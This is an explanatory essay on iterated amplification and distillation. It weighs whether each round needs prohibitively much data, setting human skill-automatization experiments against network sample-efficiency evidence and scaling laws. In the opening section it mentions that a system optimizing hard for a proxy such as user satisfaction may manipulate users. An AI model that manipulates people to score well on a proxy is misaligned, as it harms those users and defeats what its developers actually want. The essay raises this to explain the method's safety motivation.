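# Human practice, network distillation and the cost of amplified training data

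## Amplification, distillation and the argument that each round needs too much data

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to carry out or check. A person splits a hard question into parts, copies of a neural network answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The network is then trained to produce the combined answer unaided, and the cycle repeats with the improved network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), partly for safety. When developers can't measure the real goal, they usually train on a stand-in, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes hard for it may manipulate users to get it.

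The training step needs many question-and-answer pairs, and the team of a person and networks produces them slowly. People seem to need only a fairly modest amount of practice to turn a slow skill into a quick one, but networks seem to need much more. This difference is the basis of an argument that the method needs too much data to be practical.

### One question through one round

Amplification means getting better answers from a network by letting a person (or a program in the person's place) break a question into parts and call the network on each part. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The person asks three smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Three copies of the current network answer them. The person reads the answers and decides,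 which takes value judgements as well as facts, because someone has to say how much risk the city should accept. The transit question and the final answer together form an amplified example.

Distillation is the training step. A network, called the student, trains on the transit question and its final answer, along with many other such pairs, until it gives answers of about that quality in a single call. It does not learn to output the subquestions. A round is one cycle of generating amplified examples and training the student on them. In the next round, copies of the new student answer the subquestions, so the team can take on harder questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example in which the simplest task is a person judging whether one line of a log file looks suspicious, and the hardest is defending a whole collection of servers and routers.

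Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies working together do even 10% better than one copy alone, the student still has something to learn from them. This makes the method easier to start, but gains that small could mean many rounds, each needing its own training data.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses long multiplication to explain why a team that can already answer a question would still train a student. The product 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and each of those splits again until only single-digit products remain. The number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With three subquestions at every split, a tree five levels deep has 243 questions at the bottom. If the student can answer the top three subquestions directly, the problem takes three calls and some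 combining.

A separate objection is that distillation can fail no matter how much data is available. Evans and colleagues point out that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct examples.

### The comparison with practice

A calculus beginner asked for the derivative of f at x = 1, where f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ and g(y) = y − 2, might write f out as 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substitute 1 to get 9. Evans and colleagues use this problem to illustrate splitting a task into three. After enough exercises, the beginner starts to skip steps. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, treat that habit as a hallmark of expertise that comes from practice. In distillation, a student network would receive the question and the answer, 9, without the intermediate steps.

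Psychologists call the change in the person automatization. With practice, someone who used to carry out a skill step by step comes to do it quickly and with little attention. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) describes procedural knowledge gradually replacing the slow, effortful recall of facts and rules. Deliberate control stays available for catching errors and changing strategy. Amplification is roughly similar, since the person stops working through the easy parts and attends to how the harder ones fit together.

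The comparison between distillation and human practice is older than iterated amplification. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play the board game Hex using a loop they named Expert Iteration. A slow search looks ahead through possible moves, a network learns to imitate the search, and the network then guides the next search. They likened the imitation step to a person improving their intuition by studying example problems. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same loop to language models. Christiano and colleagues regard iterated amplification as closely related to Expert Iteration, the main difference being that a transit plan has no winner, as a game does, and can be evaluated only by the person's judgement.

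*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful statement of the likeness between human practice and network distillation. It starts with a teenager learning to drive, who first learns the pedals and the steering as separate subtasks and only after much repetition drives without thinking about them. The paper defines internalization in a network as a change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that lets it do in few steps what previously took many. On every input, the new network must agree with the slow procedure and be faster. The fast and slow versions must also use the same kind of network, because human practice rewires a single brain.

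Tsilivis and colleagues leave training data out of this definition. The driving analogy rests on the slow state before practice and the fast state after it, and the amount of practice between them could vary widely. The analogy therefore makes it plausible that distillation can work, but it gives no reason to expect the student to learn from as little practice as a teenager needs.

### The argument in five premises

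Written out, the argument that the price is too high goes like this:

1. People automatize a skill in hundreds to thousands of trials, where a trial is one performance of the task during practice.
2. A network needs far more examples than that to absorb the same skill.
3. Each amplified example is expensive, because it takes several network calls and perhaps a person's time.
4. The expense recurs every round, because the team's answers improve and the student has to learn the new ones.
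5. Nothing reduces the expense enough.

Therefore each round of distillation is prohibitively expensive.

Premises 1 and 2 together compare the sample efficiency of people and networks, meaning how few examples or trials each needs to reach a given level of performance. The resulting ratio doesn't determine what the data costs. Suppose people need 500 trials and a network needs 50,000 examples, a hundred times as many. At ten cents an example, the network's data costs $5,000, a very small expense in training a large model. At $100 an example, for an hour or so of an expert's time, it costs $5 million. If networks need very many expensive examples, the conclusion can hold even if premise 1 is badly wrong about people. The human figure matters mostly because it suggests that learning from less data is possible.

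Premise 3 has a long history in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed a general form of it, "scalable supervision", among five practical research problems. This is the case where an objective is too expensive to evaluate often. Evans and colleagues include the premise in their description of when someone would want iterated amplification, which is for tasks where people can't feasibly supply large numbers of demonstrations.

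### What a round costs

The expense has two parts:

cost of a round = N × c + training cost

Here N is the number of distinct amplified examples, c is the cost of producing one, and R is the number of times the student trains on each. The training cost grows roughly with N × R, the total number of times the student processes an example. The cost of producing the examples does not depend on R, because the team produces each answer only once. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, used each question-and-answer pair about ten times before discarding it.

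In the Hex experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 positions and then added three more batches of 100,000, so N came to 400,000. The search ran 10,000 simulated games to choose a move for each position, so c was 10,000 simulations and N × c was 4 billion. The resulting network roughly matched the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Distillation succeeded, but with an N far above the hundreds or thousands in premise 1. They did not measure how many positions a person would need to study. In their full training loop, the search was orders of magnitude slower than the network's training, and generating data took most of the running time.

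A network that starts with more knowledge can learn from much less data. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) used fewer than 1,000 expert human solutions to improve language models that had already trained on large amounts of general text. The models gained up to 31% on a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds. An N under 1,000 is within the human range, but improving a model is easier than teaching it everything the experts could do. A fair comparison with premise 1 would have to hold the level of performance fixed.

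Whether the data requirement is prohibitive also depends on what it is compared with. One possible comparison is skipping distillation and running the slow team every time. Suppose the next round also has N questions, each with three subquestions about as hard as the questions in the round before. Without a student, the team has to work out every subquestion the slow way, which takes 3 × N × c. Distilling first takes N × c plus training, and after that each subquestion takes one quick call to the student. Unless training is very resource-intensive, distilling uses fewer resources in total by the end of the next round. That is a reason not to give up distillation to save resources, but it doesn't show that the whole method is practical, since some other way of training the system might take even fewer.

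On a fixed budget, improving the quality of the examples reduces how many can be collected. A person who spends a day on each question, with dozens of calls to the network, will presumably give better answers than one who spends a minute, but far fewer of them.

### Three things "data-hungry" can mean

People who call networks data-hungry may have any of three quantities in mind, and the argument slides easily from one to another.

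One is the number of distinct examples, N. Premise 2 has to be about N, because N multiplies c.

The number of training passes also matters. Suppose a student needs a million updates, each on a single example. It could use a million examples once each or 10,000 examples a hundred times each. If both worked equally well, the second would need a hundredth of the amplified data for about the same training compute, but that has to be tested by experiment. Long training is therefore not evidence by itself that networks need a large N.

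The last is human time, which is part of c whenever a person helps make the example. It need not grow in proportion to N. Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, a human predictor, to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and used it in the person's place to generate most of the data. In their toy problems, tens of thousands of demonstrated decompositions were enough, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. A round could therefore use a lot of data but very little human time. It is much less clear how far this applies to questions like the transit one, because their "person" was a hand-written program, and for such questions the human predictor would have to imitate judgement.

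### Where the argument can give way

Premise 5 is a claim about remedies, and each remedy works by weakening one of the earlier premises.

Training many times on the same examples raises R and, if it works, lowers N, which counts against premise 2 if that premise is about distinct examples. Pretraining, the general training a network gets before distillation begins, also counts against premise 2, because the student may already have most of the skill and need little more training. A developer pays for pretraining once and can use it in every round.

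Synthetic augmentation means using a model to write new training texts from existing examples, without running the amplified system again. The student may still read a great deal, but most of the texts it reads no longer take c to produce. This challenges premise 3, specifically the step from "the student needs many texts" to "the team has to produce them all".

Denser signals get more out of each example. In their work on Hex, Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on the same 100,000 positions. One learned to predict the move the search chose, and the other learned to predict what share of its simulations the search gave to each possible move. Both were about equally good at guessing the chosen move, but the second was stronger by about 50 points of Elo, the rating scale chess players use, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games. The extra information required no extra search,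 because the search had already computed those shares. In on-policy distillation, another dense method, the student writes its own attempts and a teacher scores each word or part of a word. This can change c as well as N, since marking an answer and producing one may take different amounts of work.

Premise 4 also has a weakness. In its basic form, Expert Iteration discards all its data at the end of each round. Anthony and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the data from every earlier round and adds to it, so each round needs fewer new moves from the search. The old moves come from a weaker search, so keeping them presumably lowers the quality of the data somewhat. But each round only has to generate the new examples, which can take much less computation than generating the whole dataset.

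The savings from these remedies probably don't multiply. Repeating an example fifty times and writing fifty paraphrases of it may provide much the same information, and a student with strong pretraining may gain less from either. Premise 5 could be true of each remedy alone but false of them combined, or the combined savings could be smaller than the separate savings suggest.

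## How much practice people need before a skill becomes automatic

According to premise 1, people automatize a skill in hundreds to thousands of trials. Published practice experiments range from 300 to 76,725 trials. In the shortest, the skill became automatic for some people, while in the longest, people were still getting faster after 75,000 trials. Most of this spread comes from the number of different items people had to practise. It also depends on the standard for "automatic" and on whether the skill has to work on new items.

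Researchers usually test for automaticity with a task whose slow procedure takes longer for some problems than for others. Someone who adds by counting needs more time to add 5 than to add 2. Once both take equally long, the person has presumably stopped counting.

### What practice might change

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, used the term "knowledge compilation" for the way a skill becomes automatic. A beginner uses general-purpose mental procedures to recall facts about the skill and work out each step, which is slow and fills working memory. Two processes then speed this up. Composition merges consecutive steps into one. Proceduralization builds the recalled facts into the step itself, so the person no longer has to recall them.

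In Anderson's example, someone dialling Mary's telephone number, 432-2815, at first recalls the number, dials the 4, recalls that 3 comes next and dials that. Composition combines these steps into one that dials both digits, and proceduralization builds the 4 and the 3 into it. More repetition extends the step to all seven digits. Some people end up able to dial a number they can't recall. Unlike the slow procedure, which works for any number, the new one works only for Mary's.

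Compilation could in principle be very quick, because if every neighbouring pair of steps merged on each attempt, a 16-step procedure would shrink to one step in four attempts. Anderson allowed for slower merging, and working memory sets a limit, because a person can't use a merged step with too many conditions to hold in mind. He also followed a geometry student learning the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. The student first applied the rule by reading it out and fitting it to the diagram piece by piece. A few problems later, the student saw almost at once that it applied. This evidence comes from one student's running commentary, and recognizing that a rule applies is only part of writing a proof.

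Rosenbloom and Newell, in *Learning by Chunking*, proposed that people store patterns that occur in a task and combine them into larger patterns, or chunks. A person handles a chunk faster than its separate parts. They worked this out for a task with ten lights and ten buttons that the psychologist Seibel had used in 1963. Some of the lights come on, and the person presses the matching buttons. At least one light is always on, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible patterns. If all of them are equally common, two neighbouring lights are on together in about a quarter of trials, so a chunk for that pair is useful almost immediately, while a chunk for one complete pattern of ten is useful on average once in 1,023 trials. Practice therefore makes people faster quickly at first, and then more and more slowly.

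Chunking explains the shape of the learning curve better than it explains how long learning takes. A model that formed a chunk at every opportunity would have learned the whole task in three or four passes through the 1,023 patterns. Rosenbloom and Newell slowed their simulation by letting it form a chunk at only 1% of opportunities. Because they set that rate by hand, the simulation doesn't provide independent evidence of how many trials people need.

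In a third account, a skill can become automatic without any change to the slow procedure. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes that a person stores a separate memory, called an instance, every time they attend to a problem. When the problem comes up again, all its instances race against one another and against the slow procedure, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first. The more instances there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be retrieved quickly. Suppose retrieval times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2 seconds. The faster of two instances then takes 1 second on average, and the fastest of ten takes 0.2 seconds. The gains are smaller when retrieval times vary less. In Logan's simulations, the slow procedure won only 21% of races after 16 presentations of a problem, and 16% after 32.

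If Logan is right, people who practice build up a stock of remembered answers and have to go back to the slow procedure when they meet a new problem. Anderson's compilation can also produce very narrow skills, as with Mary's number, but it allows for a quick procedure that works on new cases.

### The power law of practice

In a great many tasks, average times fall along roughly the same curve:

T = B × P^(−a)

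T is the time a trial takes, P is the number of practice trials so far, including the current one, B is the time on the first trial, and a is the rate of learning. Logan's version adds a constant for the time it takes just to see the problem and respond.

In his alphabet arithmetic experiment, people judged whether equations such as A + 4 = E were true, at first by counting through the alphabet. For true equations that added 4, the best fit had B = 3,643 milliseconds, a = 0.238 and an added constant of zero, where P is the number of times a person had seen a given equation.

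- P = 1: 3,643 ms
- P = 2: 3,643 × 2^(−0.238) ≈ 3,089 ms
- P = 36: about 1,553 ms
- P = 72: about 1,316 ms

Each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 15%. The second presentation saves more than half a second, while the 37th through 72nd together save less than a quarter of a second. Cutting the original time in half takes about 18 presentations, and cutting it to a quarter would take about 340.

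This complicates premise 1, because a power law with no added constant has no point at which learning finishes, so the number of trials "needed" depends on the cutoff someone chooses. Logan thought automatization might never be complete, and he counted any single response as automatic if it came from memory, whether on the 10th trial or the 10,000th.

The law may be partly an artefact of averaging, however. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues trace the early support for it to averaging over people whose individual times fit an exponential curve better. On an exponential curve, each trial closes a fixed share of the gap between a person's current and final times. Suppose two people start with the same gap, and one halves it every 5 trials while the other halves it every 50. Their average gap halves in about 13 trials, mostly because of the fast learner. It then takes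 about 37 more trials to halve again, because only the slow learner still has much to gain. The average slows down as a power law does, although neither person's rate of learning has changed.

*Refining the Law of Practice* supports a delayed exponential for a clear majority of the kinds of task it covers. This curve allows for a slow start before the main speed-up. If individuals do follow a curve like that, asking when they have finished learning makes more sense than the power law suggests.

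Averaging over methods causes a similar problem. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, taught people an invented operation, written #. To solve 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added 17 to get 31. On a third of the trials, he asked afterward whether they had calculated the answer or remembered it. The overall response times did not follow a power law. When he separated calculated answers from remembered ones, each set followed its own power law, and the remembered answers were much faster. The overall curve bent because people moved from calculating to remembering.

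Logan had seen a similar bend in his own data. For equations that added 5, learning sped up after about 24 presentations, and several people told him they had set out to memorize these equations because they were the hardest. When he tried the task himself, he remembered G + 5 = L because G and L are his initials.

Rickard took the bend as evidence against the race model. He argued that a person commits to either calculating or remembering at the start of a trial and can't complete both at once. Premise 1 doesn't depend much on which account is right, because both describe a shift from working out an answer to remembering it, and an experimenter can count the presentations before the shift.

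### Sixty presentations of what?

Rickard had 18 people work through 12 problems, repeating each problem 90 times over five sessions. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, or about 720 trials per person, they were remembering the answer on nearly every trial. For 41% of the problems, they switched abruptly, calculating the answer up to some trial and remembering it from then on.

His second experiment used alphabet arithmetic, with 24 problems and 87 exposures to each. The shift was again nearly complete by about the 60th exposure, but this took 1,440 trials, twice as many as before, because there were twice as many problems. The length of the slow procedure made no difference. People reported remembering the answer on about 79% to 80% of trials whether the problem required counting three, five or seven letters.

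*Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991) tested the effect of set size by having people learn 6, 12 or 18 facts. The rate of learning depended on how often each fact came up, not on how many facts there were. Answering became automatic for one group after 12 sessions of practice on 40 facts. Another group learned 6 facts by rote and reached the same degree of automaticity in a single session. A further experiment found no important difference between memorizing the facts and practising the task, so most of the difference between one session and twelve seems to come from the number of facts rather than from rote learning.

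Set side by side, the experiments differ enormously in total trials and very little in presentations per item:

| Task | Different items | Presentations of each | Total trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented # arithmetic | 12 | about 60 | about 720 | Nearly all answers from memory |
| Alphabet arithmetic (Rickard) | 24 | about 60 | about 1,440 | Nearly all answers from memory |
| Alphabet arithmetic (Logan) | 80 | 72 | 5,760 | Adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2 |
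| Ten lights and ten buttons | 1,023 | 75 on average | 76,725 | Still getting faster |

The agreement in the third column is weaker evidence than it looks. Only Rickard's figures mark the point where a change was complete. The 72 and the 75 are how much practice the experimenters gave. In the lights task, people could also learn parts of patterns that many trials shared, so 75 complete repetitions understates their practice. Logan and Klapp's comparison of 6, 12 and 18 facts and Rickard's two experiments are better evidence that the number of presentations per item is what matters.

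Searching displays for target letters takes longer to become automatic. In experiments, people have often needed several thousand trials over 10 to 20 sessions. Logan suggested that the letter displays may be hard to remember, and that researchers had used a very strict standard, counting a search as automatic only when looking for more items took no extra time. He also pointed out that they usually plotted progress by session. A task with more items presents each one fewer times per session, so it looks slower to learn even when people learn each item at the same rate.

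Practice also has to be consistent. When the correct response to an item keeps changing, people typically show little or no learning. In one of Logan's experiments, people alternated between judging whether a string of letters was a word and judging whether it was pronounceable. Those who started with the word judgement gained less from seeing a string again than people who made the word judgement every time. They were just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared, so they had apparently stored the encounters but could not use them.

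### What carries over to new items

By the end of the 12 sessions of alphabet arithmetic, each extra letter to count added almost nothing to the response times of Logan's participants. When they switched to the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised, each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds, close to the 400 to 500 typical of people new to the task. After nearly 6,000 trials, they could answer the 80 practised problems quickly but still counted to solve new ones.

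Rickard found much the same. At the final test, people made errors on 2.4% of the problems they had practised and 28% of new ones. They took about 2 seconds when they remembered the answer and about 8 seconds on new problems. They lost most of the benefit when a practised problem was rearranged. People who had practised 4 # 17 = ? did about as badly on 4 # ? = 31 as on a new problem.

But new problems had taken about 13 seconds at the start of training, so something general had improved. Rickard thought this might be because people had stopped looking at the instruction sheet.

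The best evidence for wider transfer comes from *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997). Participants memorized eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 and then on Monday at 4. Each fact illustrated a rule, in this case that the second session was two days later and one hour earlier in the day. Participants then applied the rules to new times. For example, if the first skydiving session was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2.

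People got faster over several days even when the examples didn't repeat, which remembered answers can't explain. They also became slightly faster in the direction they had practised, such as working out the second time from the first, than in reverse. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign of compilation, because a remembered fact should work equally well in both directions but a compiled procedure works in only one. The difference appeared after about 50 uses of a rule. By the end of the second experiment, people had forgotten 37% of the original examples but made errors on only 3% of problems, so they can't have been relying on the examples alone.

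The second experiment covered eight rules in 1,920 trials over five days. By the last day people applied the rules faster, but hardly automatically. They still took about 6.6 seconds per problem, including the time to click on a day and an hour, and they were only about a third of a second faster in the practised direction.

The kind of practice affected how well people handled new problems. In a third experiment, one group saw only two examples of each rule, repeatedly, and another saw varied examples throughout. When both groups moved to new problems, the group with repeated examples took 11.2 seconds and made errors on 10.1% of them, while the group with varied examples took 9.6 seconds and made errors on 4.0%. The difference in errors could be chance, since error rates varied a lot from person to person, but the repeated-example group was reliably slower compared with the varied group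 and a third group that had seen a mixture. Practice on a few repeated items can therefore look very efficient until the items change, so a comparison with networks has to specify whether the test uses practised items or new ones.

### People who keep counting

Averages can also hide people whose performance never becomes automatic. In *Attaining Automaticity in the Visual Numerosity Task is Not Automatic*, Speelman and Muller Townsend (2015) asked 18 people to say how many asterisks were in each of six pictures. The pictures had between 6 and 11 asterisks, and each appeared 50 times. On average, each additional asterisk added 299 milliseconds to the response time early in training and 118 late in training. It looks as if the group gradually changed from counting the asterisks to recognizing the pictures.

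Only half of the group had got below 100 milliseconds per asterisk, the cut-off Speelman and Muller Townsend used for automaticity. A third of the group showed no steady progress towards it. One person's time per asterisk rose from 158 milliseconds to 329, so each extra asterisk slowed them more after practice than before.

After counting the asterisks, people also had to add a number to the total and judge whether the result was odd or even, which may have got in the way. But the group average was in line with earlier work that used the counting task alone. In three other experiments with a similar second step, Speelman and Muller Townsend found the shift in 7 of 16 people, 15 of 20 and 23 of 40.

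Fifty presentations may have been too few for some of them, as Rickard's participants needed about 60. But more practice doesn't always help. One participant in Rickard's first experiment, excluded from the main analysis, kept calculating through all 90 exposures. He was among the fastest of the 19 at the start and the slowest at the end. He did speed up, but by getting better at the calculation. He may have had less reason to change because calculating already worked well for him.

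### What premise 1 should claim

"Hundreds to thousands of trials" is about right for a small, fixed set of items with consistent answers. At about 60 presentations each, 10 items take 600 trials and 50 items take 3,000. That much practice was enough for most people in Rickard's experiments, but not everyone, and it produces quick answers to those items and little else. A set of 1,000 items would take 60,000 trials at the same rate, unless the items shared parts that people could learn once and reuse.

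There is less evidence on how much practice people need with a simple rule that has to work on new cases. About 50 uses seem to be enough for a quick procedure to begin to form. Full automaticity probably takes far more, since nobody in the skydiving experiments came close to answering instantly.

Broad skills take much more practice. Anderson put the minimum for any significant cognitive skill at 100 hours of learning and practice. He offered this as a rule of thumb, without an experiment behind it, and added that a student programmer has only a very modest ability after 100 hours. That is 6,000 trials if each takes a minute, or 36,000 if each takes ten seconds. Comparing designs for a city's transit system is much closer to programming than to problems like A + 4 = E. For such skills, hundreds of trials are almost certainly too few, and even thousands may cover only the first stage of learning.

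## Counting examples for people and networks on the same terms

The most dramatic figures for premise 2, that networks need far more examples than people, come from comparing a whole childhood with a language model's whole training. Dwarkesh Patel made this comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Patel called this close to a million-fold difference.

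His human figure is about right. Eighteen years of 16-hour days come to about 105,000 waking hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 an hour. The ratio of a million is probably too high, since ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a million times would take 200 trillion. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay arguing that most of the difference disappears on closer inspection, lists recent open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 to 200,000 times the person's total.

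Patel also compared how people and self-driving cars learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience, Patel estimated that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, or more. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million and 333 million hours. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so Tesla's total is about 3,600 times the teenager's, which fits Patel's range, but Waymo's is only about 70 times. Miles are a rough measure of training data, since the companies don't necessarily train on every mile, and Waymo adds billions of simulated ones.

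Leaving out the teenager's childhood would make both ratios more than 4,600 times larger. Most disagreement about sample efficiency is over choices like this one.

### Evolution and the senses

Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold any pretraining that people might have received through evolution before birth. He put the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each would be more than 6,000 times as large, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a set of trained weights. Patel thinks it more likely found good settings for learning and good objectives to learn from.

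Even a small amount of earlier training can reduce the data a model needs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of wordless grid patterns generated by simple random rules. The model then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as it did without the patterns. This gain is useful but tiny compared with a ratio of 100,000.

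Patel had another reply, which matters more for distillation. Even if evolution accounts for the trillions of tokens in pretraining, it doesn't explain why a network that has finished pretraining still needs so much data for each further skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, but AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write example solutions and grading guides. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

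A student network in distillation has also finished pretraining, so this is the right kind of comparison. But it shows how much data companies find worth buying, which may be far more than the minimum needed. A company that sells one model to millions of people wants it to handle rare cases, and can spread the expense over all those customers.

The case for counting the senses is that a child learns words while also seeing, hearing and touching things. With sensory data included, Patel put a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches a far higher figure by estimating how much information leaves the eyes:

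- about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between the two eyes
- about 200 million waking seconds by age 12
- in total, 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Forty trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bits each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who made the same point in the comments on the essay, thinks more than 99% of sensory data is visual. If someone can lose 99% of the bits with so little effect on general ability, bits are a bad measure of useful experience. That seems a good reason to discard the 15-to-1 figure, but not to go back to counting words alone, because a blind child still learns from touch, sound and moving around, and nobody knows how many tokens that is worth.

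### What a larger network would save

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel put it at 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), against roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. To find out how much size could explain, he used a scaling law from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually named after their model Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

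L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N here is the number of parameters, not the number of amplified examples, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in N would help exactly as much as the same percentage increase in D. That happens when

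α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term A/N^α is then β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. In an infinitely large model the parameter term is zero. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss gets any worse, and the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 1.82^3.57, or 8.5, so even an infinitely large network would need more than a tenth of the data.

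The published constants have a problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the paper's figures and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The paper had rounded the constants, and the fitting program had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit. The factor changes little:

| Fit | α | β | Reduction in data with infinite parameters |
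|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 times |

Patel summarized the data saving as a factor of about ten, which slightly favors the objection he was answering. With the published constants, a network of the brain's size, with 20 times the parameters of a frontier model, would need only about 4.5 times less data.

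Size matters more for networks that are small for the amount of data they get. Developers often train small models well past the compute-optimal point because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens for its size, then by the same formula an infinitely large model would need about 1/29 as much data to match it. Self-driving cars may be an example. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters at most, so its network can't use greater size to learn from less data, as a brain might.

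All this assumes the formula still holds at sizes nobody has tried. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had about 16 billion parameters, and *Skaling* (2026) presents a different formula that mostly predicts better outside the range of the data used to fit it. The formula also describes only networks trained in the usual way. *LLM Catapult* hypothesizes that brains combine an enormous number of parameters with very fast learning from small, varied datasets. If that is right, brains follow a different curve, as Patel also concluded. A larger network trained by today's methods would close very little of a gap of 100,000.

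### What one practice trial corresponds to

Lifetime totals of examples are of little use for understanding distillation, because both the student network and a practising adult start with prior learning. Rickard's participants could add and subtract before they saw the # problems, so the fair comparison is with a trained network that can already reach the answer by working through the steps.

Prior knowledge can make a large difference to how fast an adult learns. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people played a simple platform game, altered so that ladders, monsters and other objects no longer looked like what they were. Players finished the original game in under two minutes. With the main visual cues all hidden at once, they took more than 20 minutes, and many fell back on memorizing moves.

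A practice trial corresponds most closely to one run of the amplified system, since each is one pass through the slow procedure and ends in an answer to learn from. A computer can store that answer, but someone who hasn't yet memorized a # problem has to work it out again the next time it comes up.

Rickard's participants took about 720 trials to learn 12 problems. A network could get the same 720 presentations from 12 amplified examples repeated 60 times each, and the amplified system would have to run only 12 times. The 12 problems therefore correspond to N, the number of distinct amplified examples, and the 720 trials correspond to the total number of training presentations.

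Byrnes objects to counting like this when comparing brains with networks. He considers repeated training on stored data a trick that reveals little about how well the underlying algorithm learns, though he grants that it is useful when someone has plenty of compute and very little data. A developer paying for amplified examples is in that position, so it makes sense to count distinct runs when estimating the cost of a round.

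The laboratory figures also make people look better than they should, because a student has to answer questions that the amplified system never answered, and memorizing 12 answers doesn't help with those. The skydiving experiment is a closer match, and people in it were still slow after using each rule about 240 times. Comparing Rickard's 720 trials with the 400,000 Hex positions would mean comparing memorizing a short list with choosing moves on unfamiliar boards.

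A person's trial also holds more information than a basic amplified example, because the person works through the intermediate steps and the student network is not trained on them.

### Learning in the weights and learning in context

A language model can learn from an example in two ways. Training on the example makes a lasting change to the model's weights. The model can also read the example in its context, the text it is currently working with, and use it without changing the weights, but it loses that knowledge when the context ends. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its context. Premise 2 is about learning through training, because distillation has to change the weights.

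The evidence there still favours people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the example of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Today's models understand it from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and would learn much less about a new design from a handful of papers. To teach them the new design properly, an AI company would have to produce a large and varied body of text showing it in use. This is a reasonable inference from how developers train models, not the result of an experiment that varied the number of documents.

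Networks can learn much faster in the weights when developers design them for it. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues built in 2024, starts with no knowledge of a game. It learns to predict what will happen next, plans with those predictions and goes back over its old experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that after about two hours of play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. On others it failed badly, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* against about 70,000 for people. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes an older type of program that may need 37 hours of play to finish a game, whereas people usually work out even new games in under 10 hours.

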